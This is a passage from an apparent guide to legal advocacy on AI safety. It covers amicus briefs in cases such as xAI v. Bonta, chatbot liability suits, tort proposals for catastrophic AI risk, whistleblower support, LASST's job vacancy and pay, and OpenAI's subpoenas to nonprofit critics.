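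The actual situation was worse for California. On June 22 the justices asked the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before them, whether they should take the case. They do this for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). LASST did argue in its footnote, as a fallback, that the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decisions support the same result without *Stolfi*. That argument would help if the Supreme Court overturned *Stolfi* on narrow grounds, but not if it confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertising.

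The Ninth Circuit heard *xAI v. Bonta* on November 18, 2026, and hadn't ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, so at least one judge is interested in xAI's argument about limits. Developers must still post their training-data summaries during the appeal, and Judge Bernal has paused the trial-court case.

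Rashkovich expects California to win. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief, also put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low", but thought the possible damage justified the effort. If the court applied strict scrutiny, almost any disclosure law would be at risk of being struck down. Even the intermediate test would give companies a better basis for suing, and an injunction could suspend a safety law for a year or more while models improve.

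Even a complete win for LASST would not make SB 53 and the RAISE Act safe. The number of data points in a dataset is a fact, but a company's plan for managing catastrophic risk includes judgments about which dangers are realistic and how much risk is acceptable. A developer could argue that these judgments are more like the opinions in *X Corp.* SB 53 is easier to defend than AB 2013 on trade secrets, because it lets companies redact them.

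### When a brief is worth writing

Judges often find amicus briefs useless. In 1997 Richard Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, refused to accept one and complained that most merely repeat an ally's arguments, which in effect gives that side extra pages. Other judges seldom refuse briefs, since ignoring them is less work. If a group warns about human extinction in what is legally a contract dispute, a law clerk may tell the judge that the brief isn't relevant, and the judge may never read it. A judge who found a group's first brief unhelpful may also not read its second. It is safer for a group to wait until it has something to say that the parties can't say themselves. Encode took the risk of filing at an early stage of *Musk v. Altman*, and the judge accepted its brief.

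Most research on whether amicus briefs change results covers the Supreme Court. In a 2000 study of fifty years of its decisions, Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill found that a side with one or two more briefs than its opponent did somewhat better, but that a larger advantage didn't help. The briefs may not have caused the wins, because groups may prefer to join cases they expect to win. Kelly Lynch interviewed former Supreme Court clerks for a 2004 article and found that they valued amicus briefs most in technical cases. Ordinary appeals courts receive far fewer amicus briefs, so a good one may stand out more.

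By this standard, LASST's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* is useful but probably not decisive. Much of its legal argument overlaps with California's and with the brief the Knight Institute filed the same day, described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Judges may give more weight to the Knight Institute's support for a relaxed test here because the institute exists to defend free speech. LASST's distinctive contribution is practical detail about who uses training-data information and why.

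The court had more reason to pay attention to LASST's earlier brief, in the Covid-origins case against EcoHealth Alliance. The trial judge had dismissed strict liability partly because the plaintiffs themselves claimed that reasonable care would have prevented a leak. The three experts LASST recruited could explain what a judge was unlikely to know, including that laboratory accidents are more common than people assume and that new technology is making them more likely. The experts also asked courts to keep strict liability open for future research, which neither side had much reason to request. LASST itself went further, saying that work on potential pandemic pathogens at too low a biosafety level should count as abnormally dangerous. It said it might file in similar cases, depending on how courts decided them.

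Public health lawyers have begun to organise this kind of work. *Public Health is Losing in Court* (Rempe, Parmet and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Northeastern University that tracks relevant cases and brings lawyers, scientists and advocates together to write briefs. The briefs often supply scientific evidence that a party has no room for in its own filings or that falls outside the trial record.

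### Bringing a lawsuit

Lawyers who want to choose the facts and the legal theory have to bring their own case. For that they need a client with standing, a claim the law recognises, evidence connecting the defendant's conduct to the harm, and a remedy a court can order.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on Character.AI. That autumn she sued the company, its two founders and Google, with Tech Justice Law among her lawyers. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* calls it the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. Her lawyers used old doctrines, including product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective design or a missing warning. The chat logs were evidence of what the product had done, and a court could award damages.

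The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold that at such an early stage. She let most of the case continue, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle.

The settlement ended the litigation without the risk that Garcia would lose, but it also meant that no appeals court would set a precedent in her case on whether chatbot output is speech. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but lawyers can cite it, and it showed that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss. In May 2026 Tech Justice Law helped another family sue OpenAI over the death of their son, who died of an overdose after consulting ChatGPT.

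In *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring-software case that LASST follows, the judge found in 2024 that nothing in federal discrimination law distinguishes between handing a task to a person and handing it to software. In May 2025 she let Derek Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, which made the case a threat to the company's whole product.

### Harm that hasn't happened yet

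Garcia and Mobley could sue because they had already suffered harm. An AI catastrophe has no injured plaintiff until it happens, and by then there may be no working court, or no defendant able to pay. Shareholders of a company worth $500 billion lose no more if it causes $10 trillion of damage than if it causes $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

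Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would use smaller accidents to charge companies for the larger disasters they had risked. Suppose a flaw in a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident whose victim could sue. The expected toll of the larger disaster is one death, or about $10 million if we value a life at that amount. If the smaller accident happened, the court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the victim's compensation. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion is an expected cost of $10 million, which matches the risk the company imposed on everyone else.

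Weil would also apply strict liability to training and using advanced AI, as abnormally dangerous activities, and require developers to carry insurance. LASST's pathogen brief matters for AI too, because if courts hold that scientific research can never be abnormally dangerous, AI companies will cite those rulings.

A jury would have to choose a probability of an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Existing law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice or something close to it. States could change that rule, but the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the victim in this example received $5 million in compensation, the punitive award would be 200 times that. The Court has also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside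 the case, and the award Weil proposes would be based almost entirely on risk to other people.

The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first and having the same cause as the catastrophe. A developer might fix the failures that get it sued and leave the deeper problem unfixed. Still, the proposal would give companies a financial reason to worry about disasters that no plaintiff could sue over, which ordinary tort law hardly does.

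Statutes could fill part of the gap by requiring precautions before anyone is hurt, but the main AI safety statutes give private lawyers little to enforce. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue under SB 53 if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. A nonprofit lawyer who finds a breach of a company's safety plan has to take the evidence to the attorney general, as the OpenAI coalition did.

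## Getting the job and doing it

Most of a legal advocate's work happens before anyone files anything. LASST listed nine specific duties in its January 2026 vacancy for a lawyer, and only one involved appearing in legal proceedings. The rest were mostly research, drafting and talking to people.

### Tracking cases and requesting records

Tracking AI litigation starts with court dockets, the lists of everything filed in a case. Federal courts sell access to theirs online through PACER for ten cents a page, and the free site CourtListener has many of the same documents. The lawyer looks for a legal question that will matter in later cases about more dangerous systems, and for the moment when a judge is about to answer it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that moment was the motion to dismiss. A lawyer who hears about a case only after the ruling can still cite it, but it is too late to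 influence the decision.

She also has to notice the case early enough to recruit experts and co-signers, since her brief may be due a week after the one it supports. She has to read carefully, too. LASST would have caught the mistake in its *xAI v. Bonta* footnote if it had checked the Supreme Court's docket.

A good public records request names the office, the type of record and the dates, because agencies can reject vague requests and take longer to answer broad ones. A lawyer interested in AI might ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models, for its agreements with developers. A nonprofit can request a fee waiver on public interest grounds. If the agency refuses to release the records, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency. LASST files such requests, but the achievements it lists don't include any specific discovery from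 them.

### How LASST caught xAI's change of status

LASST's best-known discovery, that xAI was no longer a PBC, came from corporate filings. A Nevada company becomes a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, by stating in its articles of incorporation that it is one, and it stops being one by amending those articles. Anyone can check by ordering the amendments from the state and reading them from first to last. The work is inexpensive and rather dull.

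CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped its public benefit corporation status by May 2024. Yet in November 2024, Musk and Zilis described xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in *Musk v. Altman*. A complaint is "verified" when a plaintiff swears that its factual claims are true. Musk repeated the description in May 2025 in *Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

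This may have been carelessness. According to a footnote in the second complaint, the lawyers had left most of the earlier text alone because of a court order. OpenAI (2025) also called xAI a public benefit corporation in its counterclaims that April, although it had a strong motive to embarrass Musk and could easily have paid someone to check. In late August, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a separate case described the company as "a Nevada corporation". That wording doesn't settle xAI's status, since a benefit corporation is also a corporation, so checking it required reading the filings.

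LASST concluded that organising as a PBC does not reliably ensure that AI companies build safe systems. This one example shows that a company can abandon the status without the public, or even its opponents in court, noticing for more than a year, though it can't show how often companies do this.

Some important documents aren't in any public registry. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours in May 2025 that the operating agreement that gave the OpenAI nonprofit its powers was private, so outsiders had to rely on the company's description of it. OpenAI's new structure is easier to monitor in one way, because a public benefit corporation's certificate of incorporation is public.

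### Advising insiders

LASST's AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund offers grants for legal expenses, and its lawyers give free, confidential advice. Since directories disagree about whether the fund is still active, an insider should check that first. AIWI describes these terms:

| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who can apply | Current and former employees, contractors and other AI insiders with legal expenses in the US; also their supporters, such as journalists and relatives |
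| Proof of financial need | Not required from whistleblowers; a factor for supporters |
| What the fund pays for | Legal advice before or after a disclosure, court costs, retaliation cases, responses to subpoenas, technical experts, and lawsuits connected with the disclosure |
| What it doesn't pay for | Living expenses, personal security, mental health care, career changes or public relations |
| Timing of payment | Usually after the applicant has incurred the expense, but sometimes in advance |

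Excluding living expenses leaves a serious gap, because a retaliation case can take years and the whistleblower may have no salary. According to AIWI, insiders may be able to get grants from several funds. The fund's lawyers can also refer people to organisations that help with non-legal problems. The fund prioritises cases about frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to the Civic Tech Field Guide.

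In her first message to the fund, the insider should describe her situation in very general terms and explain how and when the fund can reach her. She shouldn't attach documents or include anything that might breach her duty of confidentiality. She should write from a new account with Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, and not use her employer's devices, networks or email. If she already has a lawyer, the lawyer should make contact instead. The fund won't support anyone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking.

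The lawyer's next job is to read what the insider has signed. In the August 2025 case, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking trade secrets before leaving for OpenAI. He wasn't a whistleblower, but the complaint describes the agreement every xAI employee signs. Employees may not disclose confidential information, even after they leave, unless their work requires it or a company officer approves. They must return every document, and if they have kept company information on a personal computer, they must let xAI check that they have deleted it.

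Contracts like this can't forbid every disclosure. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. But a dangerous decision at an AI company may not violate any law, in which case the insider needs the protection of a statute such as California's SB 53. A lawyer who misjudges whether a disclosure is protected could end her client's career.

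### Legal skills and knowledge of AI

Whitmer's background in commercial litigation suited the OpenAI campaign because the dispute was about directors' duties and control of a company, which commercial litigators regularly argue about. Rashkovich came from a Federal Trade Commission division that investigates competition in technology markets. Lawyers there demand internal documents from companies and use them to work out how the businesses really operate. At LASST he can't compel anyone to produce anything, so he has to apply the same skill to public sources.

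Neither job requires a computer science degree. LASST's vacancy listed court experience as essential and earlier work on AI or biosecurity as only preferable. The lawyer would learn about technical developments partly by working with scientists, as LASST did for its EcoHealth brief. To ask them good questions, she still needs to know things such as how developers train and test models, what a test result can't establish, and who inside a company can delay a release.

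System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, are a good place to start. A lawyer can read one alongside the same company's safety framework and check whether the company ran each test it had promised. This is like checking whether someone has performed a contract, and LASST used a similar method to audit OpenAI's 20 commitments. BlueDot Impact, a UK nonprofit, offers a more structured introduction through free part-time courses on AI safety and governance.

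### The LASST vacancy and its pay

LASST offered $150,000 to $180,000 for a full-time lawyer working remotely from anywhere in the United States. Applicants needed a JD, the standard US law degree, "from a top law school" and a licence in at least one state. They also needed at least three years of litigation or other court-focused work, which could include clerking for a judge. Experience representing plaintiffs was a bonus. LASST encouraged people who met most but not all of its requirements to apply.

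Applicants sent a CV, a cover letter of up to two pages and two writing samples by February 1. At least one sample had to be a memo or brief with substantial legal analysis that was mainly the applicant's own work. That can be awkward for a law firm associate, whose best memos are confidential and whose briefs have been revised by several partners. The easiest solution is a brief on the public docket that she drafted herself, so it helps to volunteer for one long before applying.

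The next stage was a 90-minute interview with the chief executive and the programs director, followed by a 45-minute interview with the operations director and then reference checks. LASST didn't mention a timed exercise, so the writing samples probably mattered a lot. LASST hoped to have someone in the job by mid-March.

A litigator who left a large firm for this work would take a big pay cut. On the scale that most large New York firms adopted in late 2023, an associate who had finished three years earned a base salary of $310,000, and an eighth-year associate earned $435,000. LASST was offering roughly half of the $310,000, with no annual bonus. That is still high for a nonprofit, as legal aid lawyers often start at $60,000 to $80,000. LASST also contributed $800 a month towards health costs, matched retirement savings up to 5% and offered flexible hours. Lawyers with federal student loans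 may be able to have the remaining balance cancelled after making ten years of payments while working for a charity or a government.

The main alternative is a state attorney general's office. It generally pays less than LASST, although senior lawyers in California can earn about as much, and it can demand documents that a nonprofit can't get. In June, Fortune (2026) covered an investigation of OpenAI by several states. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI that August, came from the office's consumer division and relied on an ordinary law against deceptive trade practices. A lawyer who wants to work on such cases should therefore look for consumer protection and charity posts, even if the advertisement doesn't mention AI. She would have much less freedom than at LASST, because an elected official chooses the targets and she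 usually can't discuss an investigation in public.

### Routes in

Law students can start in a clinic, where they work for real clients under a supervising lawyer. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic and Berkeley's Samuelson Clinic handle technology cases, and their students help write amicus briefs. LawAI has also run paid summer research fellowships, which are better preparation for policy work than for court. A student who wants a job like those at LASST should probably try for a clerkship after graduating. A clerkship counts as court experience, and she will see which briefs a judge uses.

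Junior lawyers mostly need practice in court, and it matters little whether the cases involve AI. Two-year public interest fellowships, such as those from Equal Justice Works, can pay for a project at a nonprofit host. These fellowships mainly support work for people who can't afford a lawyer, so a project for families harmed by chatbots would fit much better than one about future catastrophes. Small organisations sometimes give young lawyers a lot of responsibility. For example, Nathan Calvin joined Encode two years after graduating from Stanford Law School and became its general counsel.

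An experienced litigator can try out this work without leaving her job by drafting a brief pro bono, as Quinn Emanuel's lawyers did in the EcoHealth case. She should run a conflict check before offering. Many large firms represent AI companies or their investors, and a firm may turn down a case that would upset an important client even if the ethics rules allow it. A smaller firm with fewer technology clients may find it easier to take the case.

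Lawyers outside the United States would struggle to get LASST's advertised job, which required a JD, a state licence and US residence. New York and California let some foreign lawyers take their bar exams, in some cases after a one-year master's degree, but those lawyers would still need a JD and US residence. Contributing from abroad is easier. Michael Page, a London-based former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, collaborated on the Not For Private Gain letter. Lawyers in Europe can also use their own courts and regulators. For example, the Vienna privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under EU data protection law.

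### Job security

Few posts exist, whichever route a lawyer takes. LASST advertised one job, and Encode had only three full-time employees in 2025. These groups also depend on a handful of donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation for LASST, even with all the matching money, would only just have covered the salary of one lawyer at the bottom of the advertised range. Funding rose sharply in 2026 but could fall as quickly, so a lawyer who leaves a firm should ask how many months of salaries her new employer has in the bank.

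Advocates can also find it hard to build a track record. Commercial litigators can point to verdicts and settlements, but an advocate may spend a year on a petition and never learn whether the attorney general read it, or wait years for a ruling that doesn't mention her brief. For anyone who may want to return to private practice, it helps to keep a portfolio of signed briefs and published analysis that future employers can judge for themselves.

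### Subpoenas from OpenAI

Opponents can make the work unpleasant and expensive. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in *Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Encode had filed its amicus brief.

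The blogger thezvi reproduced all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned possible links to Musk or to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others demanded the identity of every Encode funder and all documents about OpenAI's governance or about SB 53, which the California legislature was still debating. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that hadn't filed anything in the case, received similar demands. He said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

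Page said that LASST also received a subpoena, which included requests about two California bills. One was SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the other was AB 501, which in its original form would have blocked OpenAI's conversion. Page was an ally of the recipients, but he was well placed to know because he had worked closely with several of them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofit critics.

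Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step in defending the company against Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side and whether they were coordinating with him. He described requests for "all" documents as standard wording that lawyers expect to narrow through negotiation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. In one case, OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk because a critic lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company had named it after the street's former name.

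OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, since it had accused him in its counterclaims of harassing the company. Page argued that the other groups' subpoenas couldn't be about the Musk case because none of them had filed a brief in it. That argument is weaker for LASST, which had helped write Encode's brief. But none of this justifies asking for everything about a state bill. The technology journalist Timothy Lee suggested that aggressive outside lawyers might have acted without much supervision, which is possible, although Kwon defended the requests afterwards. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

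Calvin's lawyers objected and handed over none of his private communications, and he said OpenAI never replied. Federal rules generally give someone outside a lawsuit 14 days to object in writing to a demand for documents. If they object, the other side has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. The First Amendment also gives advocacy groups some protection against having to reveal their supporters. The Supreme Court established this in 1958, when Alabama tried to obtain the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. But asserting these rights takes a lawyer's time, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

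A small group can prepare by finding an outside lawyer before it needs one and by checking whether its insurance covers the cost of responding to subpoenas. Its lawyers should also write every email about an opponent assuming the opponent may one day read it.
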